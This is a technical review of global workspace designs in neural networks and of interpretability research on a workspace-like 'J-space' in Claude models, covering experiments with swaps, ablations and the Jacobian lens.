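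Attention determines which networks connect to the workspace. The current task supplies a query, each network supplies a key, and a network connects when its key matches the query. An especially striking input would carry a "master key" that works whatever the task. If the vision network recognises a tiger, for example, the workspace immediately holds versions of this content for the other networks, such as the word "tiger" and a plan for running away. But the system says the word only if the speech network is connected at that moment, and runs only if the movement network is.

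VanRullen and Kanai offered a plan without experiments. Devillers, Maytié and VanRullen (2023), in *Semi-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning through a Global Workspace*, tested its core with one vision network and one language network, both of which they froze after separate training. They trained only the encoders *e* and decoders *d* that link the networks to the workspace. For an image representation *x* and a matching text representation *y*, they had four goals:

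translation: d_text(e_image(x)) ≈ y

alignment: e_image(x) ≈ e_text(y)

half cycle: d_image(e_image(x)) ≈ x

full cycle: d_image(e_text(d_text(e_image(x)))) ≈ x

The same goals apply from text to image. Alignment also pushes apart the workspace representations of mismatched images and texts. Translation and alignment need matched pairs, while the two cycles can use unpaired images and captions.

Cycle training alone can't ensure that a system translates correctly. A system that maps the letters a, b and c to the numbers 2, 3 and 1 can translate every letter there and back perfectly, even if the right answers are 1, 2 and 3. A few matched examples can settle which mapping is right. On small synthetic pictures of single shapes, a system that used cycles did about as well with 5,000 matched pairs as a fully supervised one did with 30,000. Across their experiments, Devillers and colleagues needed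 between a seventh and a quarter as many matched pairs as full supervision did. Removing either the shared workspace or the cycle training made performance much worse.

Needing less matched data is useful where such data are scarce. But most of the evidence comes from synthetic images, and image-captioning systems can already use hundreds of millions of matched pairs from the web. The experiment also involved no competition for access to the workspace, because it had only two networks, which took turns.

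Bertin-Johannet, Scipio and colleagues (2026), in *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture*, added a selector that weighs the inputs. It first blends them equally, uses the blend as an attention query, and then blends the inputs again with the resulting weights. To test it, they represented each shape as an image, a text and a list of attributes, and added noise to two of the three. They froze the rest of the system and trained only the selector's 4,544 parameters. For two rival systems, they retrained 92,578 and 113,340 parameters on the same noisy data.

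The selector did better than both rivals at most noise levels not used in training. It also helped just as much on tasks it had not trained on. Accuracy fell by less than 5 percentage points in an experiment where one kind of input was always noisy during training but could be the only clean one in the test. The selector seems to have learned something general about what a reliable input looks like.

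The benefit carried over to the more realistic problem of identifying a film's genres from its poster and synopsis. For this task, Bertin-Johannet and colleagues trained the selector and the workspace together. The system's average F1 score across genres was 65.3 out of 100 with learned weights and 60.4 with random weights. This gain is more reliable than the system's lead over the best competing method they list, which scored 63.3. That comparison is uneven because their workspace received the genre labels as an extra input during training and the main competitors did not. With a different set of pretrained image and text encoders, their system scored 53.5, slightly below a comparable rival's 54.6.

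An agent can also practise inside a latent workspace. In *Multimodal Dreaming*, Maytié, Bertin Johannet and VanRullen (2025) combined a workspace with a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. The agent had to move a shape to the centre of a small image and turn it upright. It could learn from imagined sequences of workspace states, so it needed fewer real steps than standard methods. It also kept working when either the image or the list of attributes was missing, unlike the systems it was compared with. However, the workspace had already been trained on observations from the same environment, which gave it an advantage over methods that had no such training.

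### Chaining operations through a workspace

Besides combining inputs, a workspace could keep one module's result available to the others, so that a system can apply several operations in a row and solve problems that no single module can. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025) tested this in *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*, using a task that involved adding two small numbers and keeping only the last digit of the answer.

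Their system has an input module that supplies a digit, an increment module that adds one, and an output module that gives the answer. A router, in this case a small LSTM, sets a gate *g* for each module at every step. The three gates add up to 1, and the workspace holds the weighted sum of what the modules send:

workspace = (g_input × encoded input) + (g_increment × incremented content) + (g_output × encoded output)

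To add 3 to 2, the router first opens the input gate, which puts 2 in the workspace. It then opens the increment gate three times, changing the content to 3, then 4, then 5. Finally, it opens the output gate, and the system returns 5. The router learned this sequence from feedback on whether the final answers were right, without being given the steps.

The system answered every problem correctly when the digits were simple codes and the researchers had written the modules by hand. In a harder version, it received images of handwritten digits, had to learn the increment operation, and answered 90.0 percent of the problems correctly. The researchers first trained the increment module with the correct gate sequence supplied, and the router then had to find the sequence itself.

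Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen also trained the system with some values of the first number left out. In one test, it was trained to add numbers from 1 to 7 and then had to add 9. It did better than an LSTM and a transformer in all but one of these tests, possibly because it counted up to its answers. The time it took to reach an answer grew steadily with the number it had to add. The internal states of the other two networks hardly changed over time, which suggests that they had memorised answers.

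The comparison favours the workspace system because these tests used the version with hand-written modules. That version already had an operation that adds 1 and only had to learn how many times to use it, while the LSTM and transformer had to learn addition from examples. A fairer test would give all three systems the same operation. The experiment does show that a router can learn to chain known operations through a common channel, and that the resulting procedure extends to new cases.

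The router is also simpler than the theory requires. It receives only the number to be added, not the contents of the workspace, so it cannot change the routing in response to an unexpected intermediate result. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen suggest making the gates depend on those contents, which harder problems would probably need.

### Adding a workspace to a language model

The designs described so far need either a new network or new connections between existing ones. Fountas and colleagues instead built a workspace, the Global Key-Value Workspace, into language models that were already trained. Huang and Wang (2026) describe it in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*. It operates on the key-value cache, where a transformer stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recalculating them for each new one. The method selects some components of the cache, writes them to the workspace,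 and broadcasts the result back to all the components. This lets stored information change in light of other stored information, whereas in an ordinary transformer new tokens read the existing cache entries without changing them.

Fountas and colleagues found that this improved the models' reasoning. Selecting fewer components kept much of the benefit of broadcasting all of them and used less computation. With the bouncing balls, a smaller workspace produced better predictions, but in the language models the gain seems to come mainly from the broadcast, while the size limit reduces the computation needed. Huang and Wang give no figures for either effect.

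Related work offers a theoretical reason to expect some benefit from compression. In *Bottlenecked Transformers*, Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues (2025) also rewrite the cache, revising older entries in light of newer tokens. They compare this to how a brain stabilises new memories and alters old ones when it recalls them. They argue that a model generalises best when its internal representation discards as much of the input as possible while keeping what it needs for prediction. An ordinary cache has no pressure to discard anything.

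The Global Key-Value Workspace is the only one of these systems to show a benefit in general-purpose language models. The film-genre result used realistic data but a narrow task. The evidence for better division of labour, generalising to longer sequences and chaining operations comes from experiments with bouncing balls, digits, video games and single-digit sums. Nobody has shown that those benefits persist in a network with billions of parameters and varied training data.

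No developer has publicly described a large deployed model with a built-in workspace of this kind. Open-weight models such as gpt-oss-20b use routers, ordinary attention and the residual stream. One reason may be that it is difficult to keep a separate workspace for every position in a text, and another is probably the cost of training an unproven design at full scale. Adding a workspace to an existing model avoids much of that cost, so it is easier for a developer to try.

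## Testing what a module does with a message it receives

A module in a network with a workspace might combine a message it receives with its own information, or it might pass on an answer another module has already worked out. If it only passes answers on, one module is solving the whole problem and the specialists are not really cooperating. A person reading the channel would then find a final answer, rather than the intermediate step they would find if the receiving module added its own information.

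### Why accuracy and ablation cannot settle it

In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, Diaoxuan He and Linqian Wu illustrate the problem with two modules. The source stores who holds each object. The receiver stores where each person is, and it gives the answer. Jeff has the football and is in the room, so the system correctly answers "room" to the question "Where is the football?" The source may have sent Jeff's name, and the receiver then looked up his location in its own memory. But if the source also had access to the locations, it may have sent "room", and the receiver merely repeated it. The paper calls the first case recombination and the second relay.

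Both versions have the same accuracy, and both fail when the channel is cut. They therefore give the same result in an ablation, an experiment that removes a part or a signal to see what depends on it.

Comparing accuracy with and without messages can hide the effect of their content. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) studied pairs of language-model agents that exchange internal states instead of text. On school mathematics problems, a relevant message lowered one small model's accuracy by only 1.00 percentage point compared with no message, while a message about a different problem lowered it by 6.17 points. The relevant content therefore made up for 5.17 points of the harm done by receiving a message.

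Ablation can also make a component of a language model look less important than it was, because later components often seem to compensate when researchers remove it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found that many of these later components oppose the earlier component's signal even when nothing has been removed. In four models, 52 of the 81 components they tested did so. Removing the signal also removes this opposition, which looks like compensation.

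Swapping a message for one from another input is more informative, because it changes the content and leaves the channel working. But an ordinary swap can also fail to show how the receiver uses the message. Suppose Bill has the football in the other input, the donor, and is in the hospital in both inputs. After the swap, the receiver answers "hospital" whether it relays the donor's answer or looks up Bill in its own memory.

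He and Wu choose donor inputs so that each way of handling the swapped message gives a different answer. In their example, Bill is in the kitchen in the donor input but in the hospital in the receiver's own memory. If the receiver ignores the swapped message, the answer stays "room". If it relays the donor's answer, the answer becomes "kitchen". If it combines Bill's name with its own memory, the answer becomes "hospital", which is wrong for both original inputs.

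### A small model with no hidden routes

To apply this test, He and Wu built AFGW (Access-First Global Workspace), a language model with 6.9 million parameters in which they could trace every route between modules. Each input describes four objects, four people and four locations in short records, such as "The holder of football is Jeff." One module can read only the records about holders, and another only those about locations. Two others have no records and only compete for the workspace. The type of question determines which module answers.

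The modules go through four rounds for each token of the answer. In each round, the two modules with records read them using a query that depends on the module's own state, the question and the current broadcast. Every module then writes a packet. The next broadcast is a weighted sum of these packets, with a softmax dividing the weight among the four modules and an empty option. Every module receives the new broadcast at the start of the next round. For the football question, the source's packet from the third round can therefore change which record the receiver reads in the fourth. The part of the model that produces words has no direct access to the workspace, so a message can affect the answer only through the receiver.

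He and Wu decided which records each module could read, but they trained the model only on final answers, so it had to learn what to send and how to use what it received.

### Four tests

He and Wu first tested whether the model depends on its workspace. In worlds they had not seen in training, four trained models correctly answered 98 percent of composition questions, which need facts from both memories. When He and Wu set every broadcast to zero, accuracy on these questions fell by 69 to 78 percentage points, while accuracy on questions that need only one memory fell by at most 2.3 points. Without broadcasts, the models got 21 to 27 percent of the composition questions right. The best possible guesser with access only to the receiver's memory would have got 46 to 53 percent, so the models had learned to depend on the workspace more than the design required.

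In the second test, the swap, replacing the source's third-round packet produced the recombined answer ("hospital" in the example) in 97.2 percent of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4 percent without a swap. The donor's answer appeared in 1.0 percent of cases and the original answer in 0.7 percent. As a check, He and Wu swapped the packet from the last round, which no module reads, and no answer changed.

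The third test examined how the message acts inside the receiver. A broadcast could change which record the receiver looks up, or it could enter the receiver's state directly and affect the answer from there. To separate these routes, He and Wu controlled the broadcast and the receiver's final queries independently:

| Broadcast | Receiver's final queries | Recombined answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.4% |
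| Swapped | As changed by the swap | 97.2% |
| Swapped | Original | 0.4% |
| Original | As changed by the swap | 97.2% |

Restoring the original queries brought back the original answer in 2,047 of 2,048 cases, even though the swapped message was still there. Inserting the changed queries without the swapped message reproduced the effect of the swap, also in 2,047 cases. The message therefore selects a record by changing the queries. Random changes of the same size to the queries left at least 93 percent of the swap's effect in place. Queries taken from a swap that named a third person, Cara, produced the answer for Cara in 572 of 586 cases.

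The last test checked whether one message could be useful to several modules, as a broadcast should be. He and Wu trained two models in which one source sent messages to three receivers, which stored people's locations, colours and access rights. Swapping a single packet made all three receivers give their own recombined answers in 84 percent of 1,024 cases, compared with 3 percent without the swap. Even with no swap, the models got all three answers right only 85 percent of the time, so there was little room for a higher score.

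### Networks that ignore or relay their messages

To check that the test did not always report recombination, He and Wu also tried the swap on small networks whose design fixed the computation in advance. In two of them, the receiver received only the source's packet and had to relay it. In two others, the source sent information about the person and the receiver had to look up the rest. The swap identified the right computation in all 4,096 cases.

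Other networks were free to learn what to do with their messages. One design had four modules, competition and a broadcast, but a single module could read all the records, and the output could draw on the workspace directly. Two models with this design answered every test question correctly. Removing or swapping the broadcast to the modules changed none of 2,048 answers, because one module had found both facts itself. Cutting the link from the workspace to the output made 405 answers wrong. Ablating the whole workspace would therefore have wrongly suggested that the modules were communicating.

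The most telling comparison is between two models with the same design but different training data. In both, the source could read both kinds of record. During one model's training, the researchers randomly altered the records the receiver would need, so that only the source could work out the answer. The other model trained on intact records. When tested on intact records, each model correctly answered at least 511 of 512 questions, and both failed without the workspace. An ordinary swap always produced the donor's answer in both models. In the three-answer swap, however, the model trained on altered records relayed in 511 of 512 cases, while the other recombined in all 512.

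Altering the records in a quarter of the training examples was enough to produce relay in four more models, in 428 to 512 of 512 cases each. But when the records were reliable, models learned to recombine even if one module could have answered alone. A diagram of the modules and their connections would not show which of these behaviours a system had learned. This supports *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020), which found that networks assembled from modules with intended jobs can answer accurately while the modules fail to do those jobs.

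### Removing competition and adding a second route

AFGW's modules used their messages just as well without competition, which is central to global workspace theory. He and Wu trained models in which each module and the empty option always had a fifth of the workspace, and these models were as accurate as the originals. Swapping one packet produced the recombined answer slightly less often, in 1,835 of 2,048 cases instead of 1,990. Swapping the source's packets from the first three rounds removed this difference. Learned competition had mainly concentrated the content in one packet.

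This is weak evidence against competition in larger systems, because AFGW's modules had almost nothing to compete over. Only two of them had any facts to contribute, and only one of those had to send something for each question. In an earlier set of models with the same design, the learned weights gave the source over 95 percent of the workspace and hardly varied between inputs.

He and Wu also added a second route between the two readers and switched the workspace off in half of the training examples. The two models then lost only 22 and 6 correct answers out of 512 when the workspace was set to zero, so this ablation alone would have suggested that they barely used it. But a swap changed 76 and 134 answers to the recombined answer, while random noise of the same size changed only 3 and 2. Replacing the broadcast with one from an unrelated input, instead of with zeros, also had a larger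 effect, with 96 and 84 correct answers lost.

The result held when modules sent packets directly to one another and when they wrote to several slots, as in Goyal and colleagues' workspace. It also held without retraining in worlds with eight objects, people and locations, where a swap gave the recombined answer in 95 percent of cases.

### Beyond the toy world

Recombination in AFGW means using a name to find one record in a short list, so the experiments do not show that specialists with richer skills, such as law and Spanish grammar, would combine them through a workspace. The model also did not have to discover its specialists, because the researchers assigned the records and chose which module would answer. The experiments do not show whether a workspace makes a model more capable than an ordinary network of the same size. The test works only on questions for which ignoring, relaying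 and recombining a message lead to three different known answers, which rules out requests such as summarising a report or planning a project.

As a step towards realistic models, He and Wu tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary pretrained transformer. The model first answered a question about ownership with a name. It then received a table of names and locker codes and had to give the code for the name it had just produced. Swapping the internal representation of that name increased the number of cases in which the model gave the recombined code from 12 to 71 out of 128. In 70 of the 72 cases where the swap changed the answer, it did so by redirecting the model's attention to a different row of the table. The effect was much less complete than in AFGW, partly because information about the name could reach the answer by other routes. The researchers also knew in advance where to find the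 message, which they would not know for a structure such as the J-space.

Earlier work found similar behaviour between the layers of much larger models. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) studied 18 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Swapping the state of a middle layer made a model apply the question from one input to the story in another. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model stories about characters who fill containers with drinks. They took the model's state from a story whose answer was "tea" and swapped it into a story whose answer was "coffee". A swap between layers 34 and 52 produced "beer", the other drink in the "coffee" story, because the swapped state pointed to a position in the story and the model looked up what was there. A swap after layer 56 produced "tea",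 because the state now contained the drink itself. A swap can therefore look like recombination if it comes before the lookup, or relay if it comes after.

Large models do not always rely on a single lookup method. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found that retrieval by position became unreliable in nine models as the number of items grew. The models supplemented it with two other methods, so restoring one kind of query might undo only part of a swap.

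Whole agents often relay the answer in a message even when they have enough evidence to answer alone. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, gave language models evidence for a question together with another model's draft answer. The messages helped when the receiver would otherwise have been wrong. But receivers also got 297 of the 2,667 questions they could answer correctly without the message, or 11 percent, wrong after seeing it. The share reached 32 percent for one combination of model and task. In 77 of 82 such errors that the researchers checked, the receiver had adopted the sender's specific wrong answer. The errors still occurred when the receiver answered before seeing the message, and when it was told to put its own evidence first.

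## The workspace-like structure found inside language models

Training seems to produce something like a workspace in ordinary transformers, even though nobody designs one into them. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic studied the company's Claude models and, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), described a small part of the residual stream's content that does several of the jobs global workspace theory assigns to the brain's workspace. They call it the J-space.

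Gurnee and colleagues began with the observation that people can usually put their conscious thoughts into words. They looked for internal states that dispose a model to say a particular word, now or later. Then they tested whether the model can report these states, control them on request, reason with them and use the same one for different tasks. They also tested whether it can do routine work without them. The tests concern what the states do, and the researchers take no position on whether a model feels anything. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

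### The Jacobian lens

A state in the middle of a language model is a vector of thousands of unlabelled numbers. After the last layer, the model multiplies this vector by a fixed grid of numbers, *W*, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The simplest way to read an earlier state, called the logit lens, is to apply *W* to it directly, as if the remaining layers did nothing. This works in later layers but often gives nonsense in earlier ones, because models encode information differently from layer to layer.

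The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this by estimating what the remaining layers usually do to a state. Suppose a researcher changes the state *h* at one layer and position *t* very slightly. The final states at that position and at later positions *t′* will change slightly too. The Jacobian is a grid that records how much each number in a final state changes for a tiny change in each number in *h*. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues average these grids and use the result, *J*, to read a state:

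J = average over passages, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t of (∂h_final at t′ / ∂h at t)

readout = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step. The readout gives every token a score, and the highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words that the state makes the model more likely to say.

The average covers a thousand passages of 128 tokens each. A Jacobian from a single passage mixes a state's general effect on what the model says with its effects specific to that passage. Suppose a small push in one direction raises the score of "basketball" by 2, 1 and 3 in three passages, and changes the score of "stadium" by 4, −2 and −2. The averages are 2 and 0. The direction generally makes the model more likely to say "basketball", while its effect on "stadium" depends on the passage.

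The average includes later positions because models often retrieve information before they use it. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic invited. When a model reads the name "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" even though the next word will probably be something else. Nanda attributes most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to these later effects.

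Another method, the tuned lens, trains a correction for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final prediction. It predicts the output well but tends to skip the intermediate steps. On a question with "Mars" as an intermediate step and "red" as the answer, the tuned lens gave "red" from 38 percent of the way through the model onwards. The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". Even a J-lens averaged over 10 passages found such steps better than both alternatives.

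Every token has its own J-lens vector, a direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to say that token. There are more tokens than numbers in a state, so some mixture of these vectors could reproduce almost any state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the J-space to states that are sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. They split each of the model's actual states into the nearest such sum, called the J-space component, and a remainder. The J-space component typically accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's states. The same numbers carry both parts, so the J-space component is not in a separate place in the network.

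### From "spider" to "ant"

To complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal before it can retrieve the number. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens shows it in Sonnet 4.5's middle layers.

*J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, compares the logit lens and the J-lens on a similar prompt in Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google with 34 layers. With the logit lens, "spider" appears only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, and then the readout shifts to body parts such as "legs" and "claws".

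A readout alone can't establish that the model uses the concept, so Gurnee and colleagues swap it for another. They measure how much of the state lies along the "spider" vector and how much along the "ant" vector, allowing for any overlap between the two. Then they exchange the amounts. If *a* is the amount of "spider" and *b* the amount of "ant":

new h = h + (b − a) × v_spider + (a − b) × v_ant

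If the state contains 5 units of the "spider" vector and 1 unit of the "ant" vector, the swap removes 4 units of "spider", adds 4 units of "ant", and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. When the researchers do this at every token position across a band of layers, the model's answer changes from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant.

### Reporting a chosen word

The first of the five properties is that the model can report what the J-space contains. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item from one of fourteen categories, such as sports, and then name it. When the category was sports, the J-lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When they replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

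In the swap, changing the J-space changed the model's answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) uses this result to argue that the J-space does more than mirror decisions the model makes elsewhere, since changing a mere record of a decision would not change the answer.

That reply is incomplete because the J-lens picks out directions by their effect on the model's words. Adding "Rugby" just before the answer could therefore push the word straight into the output, regardless of where the model originally made its choice. A second experiment makes this less likely. The researchers told the model that they might have inserted a thought into its internal state and asked what it detected. They added the "lightning" vector while the model was reading the user's message. The model named lightning when it reported the thought, but not earlier in its reply. It named the inserted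 concept in most trials.

A third experiment tested whether the rest of the state could have the same effect. The researchers recorded the model's state just before it answered "Tell me about" a concept, then subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. The J-space component made up only 6 to 7 percent of the variation in the resulting vector. They then repeated the category test with each part of the vector, scaled to the same size. Swapping the J-space component put the new concept among the model's five likeliest answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with only 5 percent for the remainder and 88 percent for the J-lens vectors themselves.

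Even that 5 percent depended on the J-space. When the researchers held the relevant J-space content at its original level, so that later layers could not write the new concept back into it, the remainder had no effect. The J-space is therefore part of the route by which the model reports a concept. However, a link between the J-lens and the model's words is the least surprising of the five results, because the method selects for it, and the other four are harder tests of the theory.

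### Keeping a concept active while copying text

To test control, Gurnee and colleagues told the model to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the J-lens ranked "orange" first across a range of layers. Words such as "thoughts" and "imagery" also appeared, and the last layers switched to "edly", the next piece of text to copy. When the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven". The copied sentence contained nothing about fruit or arithmetic.

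In repeated trials, a concept almost never ranked first unless the prompt referred to it. It often ranked first when the prompt told the model to think about it, especially in larger models. When the prompt told the model to ignore the concept, it ranked first less often, but still sometimes.

These comparisons overstate the model's control. In further tests, mentioning a concept was enough to put it in the J-space in most trials, and an instruction to focus on it raised the rate only a little. Telling the model not to think about the concept produced about the same rate as mentioning it. Describing the concept as irrelevant to the task lowered the rate well below that, which is the clearest evidence that an instruction can keep something out of the J-space.

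Another experiment gives better evidence that instructions affect the J-space in particular. The researchers gave the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was written in Python. They measured how strongly the word "python" was active, using the J-lens, and how closely the rest of the model's state resembled the states that real Python produces. They ran similar tests with verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters. The instruction typically raised the J-lens measure by several standard deviations but left the resemblance within about one standard deviation of its normal level. Real examples, such as actual Python code, moved the resemblance by three to six standard deviations. The model can therefore hold the word "python" in the J-space while the rest of its state still represents the code as JavaScript.

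A question can also bring a concept into the J-space without naming it. The researchers gave the model a passage that stopped just before an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the readout. When they asked for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the passage.

### Unspoken steps in reasoning

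The spider swap suggests that the J-space carries intermediate steps in reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues tested this more broadly with 50 factual prompts that each required one unspoken step. They swapped the concept in that step for a random one from the same category and counted a success when the answer matching the new concept became the model's first choice. The swap succeeded in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and in 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

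The J-space can also hold a plan. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model continued, "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens showed "fight" before the model had begun the second line. When the researchers replaced the planned "fight" with "light", the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it.

The factual swaps might work only because the vector for "ant" overlaps with the vector for "6". Inserting "ant" would then also insert "6", and the later layers would only have to pass the answer on. In the terms of He and Wu's test, this would be relay instead of recombination. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer itself, at different depths in the model. If overlap were the only reason, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.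 The intermediate swap took effect about 17 percent earlier, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has worked out the answer.

Nanda finds this persuasive for Claude, but the result did not hold when Nanda and two colleagues tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. Swapping the answer worked better there than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy and relied on closely related pairs such as France and Paris. Both might share a general "Frenchness", which a model could combine with the idea of a capital city to reach "Paris" without first identifying the country.

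Arithmetic is a cleaner test because an intermediate number has no such natural association with the final result. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens shows 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers of Opus 4.5. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 made the model's top answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The answer depended on which step 63 replaced, so the swap can't have simply inserted an answer already associated with 63.

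This is strong evidence of recombination, but it comes from a single calculation. Nanda's team could not reproduce the arithmetic or poetry results on Qwen, though Nanda thinks a mistake in their experiment or Qwen's weaker abilities could explain the failures. In Sonnet 4.5, some of the calculation seems to happen outside the J-space, since swapping the 4 or the 17 for another number had almost no effect.

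Gurnee and colleagues also built representations of intermediate concepts without the J-lens, by averaging the model's states over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways. They split each representation into a J-space component and a remainder, as they had in the reporting test. Across 90 two-step prompts, swapping the J-space component produced the new answer in 61 percent of trials, about the same as swapping J-lens vectors directly. Swapping the remainder produced it in 28 percent, but this fell to 6 percent when the researchers held the intermediate concept's J-space content fixed. The remainder matters more here than in reporting, but mostly because later layers use it to put the concept back into the J-space.

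### One concept used for several tasks

To test for broadcast, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 for different facts about France and made the same swap, from "France" to "China", each time. The model gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. Anthropic also reports that it gave the yuan as the currency. The same edit worked for several kinds of question, as expected if the model uses a common representation of the country to answer them all.

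The full test, which covered countries, months, animals and number words, was less successful. Each category had four kinds of question and four items, which gave 12 possible swaps for each question and 192 in total. The right new answer became the model's first choice in 76 of the swaps, or 40 percent. Doubling the strength of the swap raised that number to 101.

At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps worked and none of the 48 number swaps did. Months and animals accounted for the other 34 successes. Swaps usually failed when the original concept had been only weakly present in the J-lens readout. For example, if the model is hardly using the "three" vector, removing it has little effect. After a failed swap, the model usually gave its original answer, though the new one often moved up the ranking, which explains why a stronger swap sometimes helped.

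Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for the numbers: the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that do not match the J-lens vectors for number words. The successful swaps of 21 and 42 show that at least some numbers pass through the J-space when the model has to calculate with them.

These results support a common format for some concepts, but they do not show that everything the model knows is available to every task. The evidence is good for countries, but this test provides none for numbers.

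### Tasks that bypass the J-space

In global workspace theory, practised routines can run without the workspace. To test whether this also holds for the model, Gurnee and colleagues used eight short passages without naming their languages. In one example, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model was reading the question about a Spanish passage. The model then said the passage was in French. Its example of a famous author who wrote in the language changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, and its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour".

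But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence they had inserted. Across the eight passages, answers that named or reasoned about the language followed the swap almost every time, but the swap had little effect on the model's ability to continue the text or spot the inserted sentence.

The language's name appeared in the readout about equally often in all these tasks. A word's presence in the J-space therefore doesn't prove that the model is using it for the task at hand.

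A word's absence from the readout also does not prove that the model lacks the information. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model text with line breaks at a regular width. The model continued the text with breaks in about the right places, although no numbers appeared in the readout. When they asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the readout and the model answered 46. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not move the line breaks. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S".

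The model evidently tracks line length in some other way, and brings the count into the J-space when it has to report the count or use it further. The researchers found the same pattern across eleven passages.

### What ablation destroys and spares

Swaps test one concept at a time. To test what the J-space contributes as a whole, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token position across a band of layers. They kept any vector whose token was among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would not simply remove the word the model was about to output. The version that covered the most layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero.

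They then tried fourteen tasks, counting mathematics problems with and without written-out working as two:

| Effect of ablation on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none, even at the heaviest setting | Multiple-choice questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, finding answers in a passage, classifying sentiment, judging grammar |
| Scores fall well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5 | Two-step questions, trivia, analogies, translation, summaries, sonnets, decoding a simple cipher |
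| Much more damage without written-out working | School mathematics problems |

The researchers suggest that writing out reasoning helps models with mathematics because it puts intermediate results in the text. A model that answers (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 immediately has to hold 21 and 42 in its internal states. If it first writes "4 + 17 = 21", later steps can retrieve the 21 from the text through attention, so the model depends less on its J-space to hold it.

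Gurnee and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as a division between shallow tasks and those that need flexible use of inferred content. The tasks also differ in the kind of answer they require. In every spared task, the model can choose a label or copy from the prompt, whereas most of the damaged tasks require words that the prompt does not contain. Removing word-related directions could damage such tasks even if they needed little reasoning. Performance on trivia fell sharply, for example, although many trivia questions need only one fact.

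The swaps are better evidence about reasoning because they change one concept and leave the rest of the state in place. Anthropic writes that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" without its J-space, but that claim is stronger than these scores justify.

Ablation changed the predicted next word much less on ordinary text than on two-step questions. The model stayed fluent, but some of its predictions became more generic. In one passage, its predictions no longer reflected the nationality of the botanist behind a species name.

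The J-space can matter more for avoiding a word than for saying it. In one test, the researchers described a trip with croissants and the Louvre, then asked the model to name either the country or a different one. When they removed the "France" vector from the earlier layers in which the J-space operates, the model could still name France. But across 63 such examples, it gave the answer it had been told to avoid about five times as often as before.

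### Limits of the lens

The J-lens can name only concepts that have a token of their own. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears as two separate words, "blackmail" appears only as "black", and "photosynthesis" only as "phot". Someone reading the list has to guess what these fragments refer to. Swaps can fail for the same reason. When the model was asked the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the first fragment of "Tchaikovsky" for that of "Beethoven" did not change its answer.

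Gurnee and colleagues built a second tool, the template lens, for longer words. For each of about 12,700 words, they had Claude write short passages that stop just before the word would naturally appear. They averaged the model's states at those points and worked out what distinguished them from the states for other words, which gave a vector for each word. Replacing the Tchaikovsky vector with the Beethoven vector changed the model's answer from "Russian" to "German". The template lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens. But users must choose the vocabulary in advance, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips to the answer.

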